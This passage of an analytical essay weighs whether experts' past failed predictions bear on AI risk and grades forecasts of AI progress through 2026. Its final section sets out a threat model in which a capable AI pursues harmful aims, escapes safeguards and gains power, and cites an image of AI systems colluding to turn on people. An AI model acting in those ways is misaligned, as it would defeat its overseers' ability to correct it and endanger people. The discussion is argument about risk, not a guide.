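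He found no reading on which either argument is strong, and asked his readers to tell him if they caught him doing it again. Rutherford's error is still evidence about experts, because he knew as much nuclear physics as anyone alive, whereas the people who feared coffee had no comparable knowledge. The mirror argument is about as good as Russell's if a skeptic uses Morgenthau as the example instead of coffee.

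### The missing columns

Each argument uses one half of a record. The examples below, which are only illustrations, show what the other half looks like.

| | Proved wrong | Proved right |
|---|---|---|
| Denied that a technology would work | Newcomb on flight, Bohr on nuclear energy | Physicists on perpetual motion |
| Warned of serious harm | Morgenthau on nuclear war | Physiologists on leaded gasoline |

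The warning about leaded gasoline was early, expert and precise. As Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that the lead additive would be a serious menace to public health, because lead dust would collect near the ground on busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist on the project at General Motors, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, though it had no experimental data. He was confident that the average street would be "so free from lead that it will be impossible to detect it". Two years later, five workers at one plant that made the additive died within days of each other.

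In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. He was right, and by the mid-1970s cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and as much again in Europe. The phase-out came 50 to 70 years after his warning. The European series of reports that covers leaded gasoline also covers tobacco, mercury in fish and DDT, according to the Nature Institute, an American research organization. In each case people gave early warnings and nobody took preventive action.

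Midgley knew that the technology worked, and his reply confidently dismissed a *risk*. It therefore resembles the position of today's risk skeptics more closely than anything Rutherford or Wright said. But those reports selected their cases because the warnings had gone unheeded and proved right, so neither the series nor Mueller's list can supply a base rate.

### Counting only what turned out safe

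Yann LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have both made the mirror argument using past technologies rather than prophecies. Andreessen discussed fire and the myth of Prometheus. In a public debate about AI risk, LeCun listed writing, the printing press, trains and computers, each of which had alarmed some people.

Critics object that this argument is circular. Every technology on the list is one that people still use and regard as broadly safe. A technology that proved too dangerous, such as the passenger airship or a pesticide that caused cancer, drops out of use and off the list. The premise then means only that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe, which is true by definition. Applying it to AI requires first assuming that AI will turn out to be safe.

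The objection is sound, though it would lose its force if someone counted every technology and found that nearly all of them were harmless. It applies equally to the argument against skeptics, which cites technologies that were eventually built, such as flight and nuclear energy. It is also true by definition that experts were too pessimistic about technologies that were eventually built, and applying this to AGI assumes that AGI will be built.

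A second weakness of LeCun's examples is that some of the feared effects did happen, though most people today don't regard them as disasters. He recalled that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press because it feared losing control of doctrine. Within a century of Gutenberg, the Reformation had proved the Church right. The kings who distrusted coffeehouses also predicted the effect correctly.

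### Extinction and lesser harms

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any list of extinction warnings that a person can read must therefore consist entirely of failures, whether such warnings were always baseless or right one time in five. The argument from past dismissals differs because a record of dismissals can include both correct and mistaken ones.

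Humanity's survival so far is some evidence about how reliable these warnings are, even though nobody would be around to observe extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, yet has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Suppose experts had issued ten separate extinction warnings, each with a date that has now passed. If each had a 1% chance of being right, humanity had about a 90% chance of surviving them all. If each had a 20% chance, humanity's chance of survival was about 11%. Our survival would then favor the lower rate by roughly 8 to 1.

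It is hard to find ten such warnings. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world, but there is little sign that anyone seriously did. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which were killing people. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He was not a specialist, and specialist physicists had already checked and found no danger. Nuclear war is the main earlier case in which large numbers of well-informed people feared for the survival of civilization or the species. One case is far too few to establish how often such warnings are wrong, and this one could still come true because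 the weapons still exist.

Warnings of lesser harm are different, because people survive to check them. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, made the best attempt at a count, for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which somebody claimed that regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist. They found 88, and then compared each with the current scientific evidence. Only four held up:

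- the US program of 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- the warning label that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin in 1977
- restrictions on irradiated food
- extra planting of corn in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return

About a third of the 88 were real dangers, including acid rain. The science was unsettled for another third. The rest failed to qualify for other reasons, for example because no regulator had acted.

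Most of the alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner checked were not established false alarms, so lists of famous ones can't be taken on trust. But four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false, because Hansen and Tickner began with alleged false alarms rather than warnings in general. They also counted a case only if regulators had acted and scientists were later at least 67% confident that there was no danger. Few things pass the second test. For example, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". The first test excluded the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. It also excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led some parents to leave their children unprotected. A count of false warnings, rather than mistaken regulations,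 would have to include both.

Even a perfect count of this kind would provide little evidence about extinction, because regulators have long dealt with additives and pollutants but never with machines more capable than people. Warnings of extinction can also be wrong while warnings of other harms from AI are right. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) rejected a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee's televised forecast that the human species might not be here in five years, but he also wrote that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks. A skeptic who cites past panics to dismiss the extinction forecast has given no reason to dismiss these other concerns.

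### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if people act on it and prevent the disaster. Many people remember the Y2K bug this way. Older software stored years as two digits, and programmers feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail when 1999 became 2000. Almost nothing happened, partly because programmers had been working on the problem for years and governments had spent billions on it. Henderson's 1925 warning about lead looks prophetic only because so many governments ignored it, and if they had listened, people might now count it as a false alarm too.

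So the record makes warnings look less accurate than they were. Dismissals can also help prove themselves wrong, as Rutherford's may have done by provoking Szilard, but this should be more common among warnings because they are meant to prevent what they predict.

Still, this defense needs evidence that the warning made the difference. Critics of the Y2K effort have pointed out that countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. Birth rates fell roughly as von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted, but nobody built the "peoplo-stat" they proposed to control population. Some governments promoted family planning because they feared overpopulation, but birth rates also fell in countries that did not, as people moved to cities and women gained education and access to contraception.

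The wording of the original warning also matters. Morgenthau said he did not believe anything could be done to prevent a nuclear war, so his admirers cannot say that people prevented it by listening to him. The 1982 bestseller *The Fate of the Earth*, also on Mueller's list, said that humanity would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and dying out. That warning did include a way to avoid catastrophe, but humanity has so far neither abolished the weapons nor died out, which is evidence against the word "soon".

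Mueller himself gives the defense some support. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial arguing that human society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If nuclear weapons are an example, people had to decide to restrain them, and it is hard to see why they would have done so without being told that the weapons were dangerous. Mueller's history may be a good reason to think that an AI catastrophe is avoidable, but it does not follow that the warnings are empty. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is likewise a conditional. If governments stop everyone from building it, humanity's survival will not be evidence for or against the book's claim.

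### Applying the argument to the people who use it

If Yudkowsky is right that experts judge what is possible by what they can already see how to do, this should make us doubt both people who say that AGI is a century away and people who say that nobody will learn in time to make a superhuman AI safe. Safe AI is a technology too, and people who cannot yet see how to build it may be as wrong as Wilbur Wright was in 1901, when he expected flight to take fifty years.

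Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a method for making AI safe is useless if it comes after the dangerous system, so it may be too late even if it arrives sooner than pessimists expect, as inventions usually do. That is a fair point about the stakes of being late. But to be nearly certain of the outcome, they need to know how fast safety research will move relative to AI development, and they themselves argue that experts are bad at judging the speed of even one line of research.

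Distrusting confident predictions from both sides leaves a reader closer to their starting estimate, not at fifty-fifty. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance. If they treat a confident warning as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, their estimate rises to 69%. If they give the same weight to a confident dismissal, it falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the history of failed predictions persuades them to cut both ratios to 2, the warning raises the estimate only to 18%, and the dismissal lowers it only to 5%. The result then depends more on the starting estimate, which has to be justified separately.

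This rules out being nearly sure in either direction on an expert's word. Alexander criticizes the mirror argument but is himself far from certain. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist and AI-risk skeptic Steven Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. Pinker finds such numbers extraordinary, and observes that they make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. They are extraordinary, but a thirteen-point shift between essays at least fairly reflects how little anyone knows. Whether a risk of that size would justify costly precautions is a separate question.

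### The flight case as an argument against AI

Yudkowsky and the management scholars Felin and Holweg draw opposite lessons from the Wright brothers' story. Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) uses the experts' dismissal of flight to support doubts about what AI can do.

In their account, the evidence before 1903 was firmly against human flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out in 1888 that no flying bird weighs more than fifty pounds and that the heaviest, such as turkeys and bustards, struggle to take off. Newcomb added that the condor can hardly fly after a big meal. Otto Lilienthal had died in his glider in 1896, and Langley's machine had just crashed in front of a crowd. A Bayesian adjusts beliefs to evidence by the rules of probability, and they write that "no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight". The Wrights believed in it anyway.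 They had a theory that the problem consisted of lift, propulsion and steering, and they ran experiments to produce the data that did not yet exist.

Felin and Holweg argue that a language model can summarize knowledge in new ways but cannot create it, except by a fluke, because it learns from what people have already written. They imagine a model trained on every text that existed in 1633. If it were asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes around the Sun, its answer would match the great majority of its sources and describe him as deluded. Its output would be more likely to support Tycho Brahe's astrology.

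They admit that they "opportunistically selected" the flight example, and that some beliefs which look deluded really are. They also overstate how bad the evidence was. Before his death Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides, and in 1896 Langley had flown unmanned, steam-powered models over the Potomac. A careful forecaster would have given these results more weight than the size of turkeys. The people who dismissed flight weighed the evidence badly, and the case does not show that following the evidence would have led everyone astray. (Felin and Holweg also quote Kelvin's denial in its blunt, unsourced form.)

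A larger problem is that the paper's conclusion resembles LeConte's. LeConte inferred a limit on anything that flies from the birds that existed, and the paper inferred from the language models of 2024 that a model "inherently" cannot go beyond its inputs. One could answer that LeConte had only a correlation, while the paper has an account of how the models work. Any skeptic should make this reply to premise 4, and it means that the argument has to be judged on that account and not on the Wrights' success. The account has done badly. Claude contributed to the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which is hard to describe as summarizing what people had already written. A footnote does allow that future AI systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning the paper reserves for humans, and the paper would have held up much better if its conclusion had included that sentence.

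## How have forecasts by AI skeptics turned out so far?

Forecasts about AI are better evidence about AI skeptics than anything Rutherford or Newcomb said. The organizers of a forecasting contest write the questions before anyone knows the answers, so nobody can choose cases based on how they turned out. They also score every answer, including "this won't happen", a kind of forecast missing from Albright's results. And because the forecasts are about AI, we don't have to decide whether a language model is more like an airplane or a perpetual motion machine.

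The contests mostly compare AI specialists with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually about near-term world events. Few participants would call themselves skeptics. The superforecasters were the more skeptical group only in the sense that they expected less progress on most AI questions.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament about threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had answers by the time it was written.

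Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In July 2025, a model from OpenAI and another from Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

The likelihood ratio between the two groups is 8.6 divided by 2.3, or about 3.7. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now think there is a 79% chance that the experts do. But the experts were surprised too. By the same measure, a forecaster who had said 50% would have done better than the experts by almost 6 to 1, and better than the superforecasters by about 22 to 1.

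The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the results of three more AI questions, which asked about scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For the scores that AI models reached, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4% on MATH (competition mathematics), 25% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 43.5% on QuALITY (understanding long texts). The superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, which is far too high because the results are not separate pieces of evidence. They all came from the same general improvement in language models, and anyone who failed to expect it was likely to miss all four. If the results were perfectly correlated, they would count as one question, with a ratio between 2 and 4.

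Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. Expecting little change works well in most subjects, but it worked poorly for AI.

The same tournament also counts against the idea that experts generally underestimate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both questions, which made their forecasts less accurate, although the same optimism had made their AI forecasts more accurate. If experts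 judged every technology by what they could already see how to do, as premise 3 says, they should have been too pessimistic about carbon capture as well.

An earlier series of contests, started in 2021 by the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt, produced similar errors about AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. Accounts differ on who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says experts were even further off than the forecasters, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters made the largest errors. It adds that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

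### Famous problems in mathematics

AI researchers made one of the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median answer was about 2054. He dates the first AI solution of a Millennium problem to September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, list the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis among the year's AI-assisted results.

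A median of 2054 still leaves some chance that AI could do it by 2026. If the chance were the same every year and reached 50% after thirty years, it would be about 4.5% for the first two years. An event with that probability should sometimes happen, as with Fermi's ten percent. One could also object that AI did not solve the problem alone, because a mathematician guided Claude to the Riemann proof. That objection would be hard to extend to the whole year, since Todd counts hundreds of important open problems that AI had solved by October.

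The researchers may not have held their answers very firmly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous edition of the survey, which polled 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year. The combined forecast gave a Millennium-type problem a 50% chance of being feasible in 27 years, or around 2050. But it also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Those dates are 69 years apart, even though the two events are nearly the same.

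The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was asked. A random half were asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away, while the other half were asked for the probability by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. Bohr had a detailed theory behind his pessimism about nuclear energy, but answers that double with the wording probably have no worked-out model behind them. Yudkowsky concluded the same about the panelists at his conference. This makes the 2054 estimate easier to disregard, but also a weaker example of a confident dismissal.

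Hardly anyone did much better. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), a forecasting project, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The event happened within that period, so the forecast was not wrong, but it comes to only about 6% a year if spread evenly. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

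The computer scientist Christian Szegedy did better in 2020 with a much cruder method. He reasoned that because computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should pass them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians took this as a joke because it rested on only two data points, and says the estimate now looks conservative. One success does not make this a sound way to forecast, and other bold guesses failed. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025.

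### How well did people predict 2025 and 2026?

Shorter-term forecasts by people who followed AI closely were much more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The table compares the median forecast with the result.

| Question | Earlier value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
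| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

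The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat high on one and too low on two. They expected about half the revenue the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. OpenAI raised its own risk ratings for cybersecurity (the forecasters had given this a 60% chance), model autonomy (65%), and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (30%).

Half of the survey's respondents expected machines by 2030 that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, so this was not a group of skeptics. Those who expected such machines later forecast slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, although the difference was not statistically significant. Many in the later group still expected the machines within fifteen years, so they were skeptics only by comparison. But the result shows that someone can expect a longer wait without misjudging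 the next year.

Epoch AI explains that a person may think AGI is far away because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks reveal little about progress toward AGI. Ege Erdil, one of the founders of Mechanize, has publicly given the second reason for expecting AGI to take several decades, so high benchmark scores don't count against him as they do against people who expected low ones.

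In Todd's scoring, which covers the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most people forecast. AI systems scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to do tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies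 had $100 billion by July.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and wanted to rebut the charge that AI is overhyped, so the ranking is less reliable than the tournament's results, though Todd's own errors were counted too. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the stated range, and two were much too low. Todd gives two reasons for these errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd assumed something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Second, Todd overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. In that case, a forecast that adds only two more points for the next period will be far too low. Yudkowsky proposed that Wright and Fermi erred because they couldn't see how an invention could work, but neither of Todd's mistakes was of that kind.

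### Claims by named skeptics

Group medians give little information about the people whom writers on AI usually mean by "skeptics". The best known is Gary Marcus, and his record is mixed. In October 2023, he wrote in *Math is hard* (Marcus 2023) that language models do not "truly understand" multiplication, however large their training data. He was discussing a model built for arithmetic that got about 70% of a set of multiplications right, and he was correct that a calculator with that score would be useless. Like Rutherford, he then generalized from a system he was right about. The general claim is harder to score, because it has no date and any test result could be consistent with a lack of true understanding. If it is read as a prediction that such models would stay bad at mathematics, it proved badly wrong within three years.

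Marcus did much better when he set a date and a criterion. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct. He also rejected Elon Musk's April 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) notes that Musk has since moved the date to the end of 2027 and that Musk did not reply to his two offers of a million-dollar bet. But Todd reports that in July 2025 the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

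Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is a more careful skeptic. After AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not" (reproduced in Willison 2025). The proof came sixteen months later. Few modern cases could be closer to that of Rutherford and Szilard, since Litt was a specialist speaking publicly about his own field. But his statement was defensible given what anyone could know at the time. He said only that a proof was not *clearly* coming, and he added that some or all of the obstacles he listed might be solved soon.

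Litt's bet is easier to score. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave three-to-one odds, which make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him less than a year later as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet." If he does lose, something he gave at most a 25% chance will have happened. That would be an ordinary miss, and he conceded the likely loss almost four years early.

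In 2022, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett thought that people who expected extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years were overstating their case, and they offered a bet against short timelines. According to later notes in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December.

A correct claim about what AI cannot do now can soon be out of date, and someone who repeats it a year later may be wrong. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote that top human forecasters still beat every language model on questions about politics or society. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he judged that this had probably been true at the time, but that AI forecasters were now close to the top humans.

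### People who expected too much

Anyone who simply believed AI researchers would also have made large errors in the other direction. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) compares this prediction with later results. A computer did prove the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but not until 1996. Simon went further in 1965 and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

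In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so this case, like Wilbur Wright's remark, depends on a doubtful source. Simon's forecast doesn't have that problem, because he made it in print. He was predicting his own field and gave a date, and his error was as bad as Bohr's.

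Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better at the job within five years, though he added that it might take ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks the forecast as missed. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later. Hinton's mistake was partly about the job, since radiologists do more than read images.

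Forecasts about self-driving cars were also too early. Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Driverless taxis do now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the forecasters were right that the technology would work.

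People remember these forecasts because they failed, so they have the same selection effect as the cases of flight and fission. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates twelve predictions about 2025 that had caught its author's attention. Marcus's was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false, nine of them because they expected too much of AI. The author warns that people who make striking short-range predictions tend to be those who expect a lot. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, everyone answered the same questions about 2025, and the median forecast was close on most benchmarks and more often too low than too high. Someone could therefore argue either that people overestimate AI or that they don't by citing only one of these sources.

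A few enthusiasts have published forecasts detailed enough to grade as a whole. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes sixteen months. They graded their own work, but Todd's figure of 70 to 90% is similar. By this measure, the scenario was more accurate than most of the cautious forecasts.

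Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026, and he reviews the results in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He correctly foresaw chatbots with hundreds of millions of users (he now says billions) and AI assistants that work for long periods on their own. He expected new chip factories sooner than they came and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps, which it has not done.

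Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the wider economy have held up. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there had been none when Todd wrote in October. This somewhat supports skeptics who say that companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly. But it does little to favor skeptics over believers, because both made the same forecast. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had no GDP growth from AI in 2026, and Todd thought most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. Customers were also paying AI companies far more than even enthusiasts had expected, which complicates the skeptics' case.

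### How far these results reach

Almost all the scored forecasts come from five years of unusually fast progress. The errors of 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on whether the speed-up of 2024 would last. It did, and people who had doubted it were wrong about many benchmarks. If it had not lasted, the same people would have been right about nearly all of them, with no better reasons, so a hundred such misses may represent only two or three independent mistakes.

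A trend can also stop. Simon extrapolated from real successes, including a program that had proved theorems in logic in 1956, but progress then slowed. In May 2026, one of the mathematicians in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that AI mathematics was "not about to reach a plateau". It was a good bet, as the Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof followed within six months, but the scored forecasts could not have guaranteed it.

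Most of the questions were about benchmarks or mathematics, where anyone can check the answer. AI developers can train their systems on such tasks because a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones. After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever". Epoch AI similarly argues that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research with millions of lines of code, so a high score does not mean that AI can do the whole job. Skeptics can fairly make this argument if they did not cite the earlier low scores as evidence.

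The people who underestimated AI progress also had little in common. Superforecasters seem to have relied on the fact that most things change slowly. The surveyed researchers answered quickly, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. Marcus argues from how language models work, Litt from what mathematical research requires, and Erdil from the gap between doing well on tests and doing a job. If superforecasters forecast MATH scores badly, that is a reason to distrust their forecasts for the next such benchmark, but hardly a reason to distrust Erdil, who may have expected the same scores as everybody else.

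Superforecasters and surveyed researchers have given probabilities that were too low when they thought AI was unlikely to reach a certain score or solve a well-defined technical problem within one to three years. This record justifies raising similar forecasts today. If a superforecaster gives AI a 5% chance of solving a new mathematics benchmark within two years and an AI specialist gives it 15%, the specialist's figure is the better starting point, and perhaps still too low. Company leaders' forecasts need the opposite correction, allowing up to three times as long as they predict. Forecasts about jobs and economic growth have not needed to be raised so far.

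Almost no forecasts of AGI can be scored yet, because most put its arrival in 2030 or later. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

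## Does a poor record on capability discredit doubts about danger?

A risk skeptic may accept that AI will soon be able to do almost anything and still doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. Rutherford, Fermi and Wright instead doubted that something could be done at all. In 1939, one physicist might have said that a nuclear chain reaction was impossible, and another that it would work but that no government would ever use it to destroy a city. The reactor of 1942 proved the first wrong. The second was wrong too, but the reactor could not have shown this, because the mistake was about how governments would behave.

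### What a catastrophe needs besides capability

For a highly capable AI system to cause a catastrophe, at least three more things have to happen:

- The system, or whoever controls it, pursues aims that are harmful to people.
- Safeguards fail, so that nobody notices and stops it in time.
- It gains enough power over money, machines, weapons or people to do the damage.

Suppose that in 2022 a skeptic gave highly capable AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. If it arrived, the skeptic saw a 10% chance that it would have harmful aims, then a 20% chance that safeguards would fail and a 50% chance that the system would gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the four figures gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. If the skeptic now raises the first figure to 80% and changes nothing else, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.8%. Correcting the large error about capability still leaves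 catastrophe very unlikely on the skeptic's other estimates.

The skeptic should probably change some of the other figures as well. A system that plans and writes software better than expected can also gain power more easily than expected. If it arrives early, people have less time to build and test safeguards, although capable AI could help with that work. The skeptic has less reason to change the estimate for harmful aims, because a machine's ability to prove theorems reveals little about what it will try to do. If that estimate stays the same but the chance of safeguard failure rises to 40% and the chance of gaining enough power rises to 80%, the total becomes about 2.6%, thirteen times the original figure.

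Capability matters even more when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Criminals and hostile governments already exist, so a skeptic can't dismiss this danger by expecting AI systems to behave well. The skeptic has to rely on safeguards and on limits to what the systems can do.

### Expecting powerful AI without expecting doom

Barnett and the other two founders of Mechanize, who accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of telling unfalsifiable stories, expect AI to become very powerful. Their reasons for rejecting doom are about AI's aims and safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. They argue that predicting what a trained system will want once it has power will be as hard as it would have been to predict from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream. The Mechanize founders reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains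 nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly, much as learning adjusts the connections in a brain. They therefore think upbringing is a better comparison, and give the example of someone raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral, who will almost certainly come to think so too.

One can object that children, unlike an AI, share inborn social instincts with the people who raise them. But neither the argument nor the objection depends on how fast AI is advancing, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports neither.

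Their argument about safeguards does depend on speed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try, because they have to develop their methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage in which people can observe problems and correct them. OpenAI's models became far more controllable through this process between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although no one discovered a general solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

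Developers can correct many successive versions if that stage lasts ten years, but perhaps only one if it lasts three months. Someone who has repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress may therefore also have overestimated the time available for corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily make this argument, because they think slow progress would not help much either. They compare AI systems to enslaved dragons that will eventually "look at each other and nod and then roast you", however slowly they grow up.

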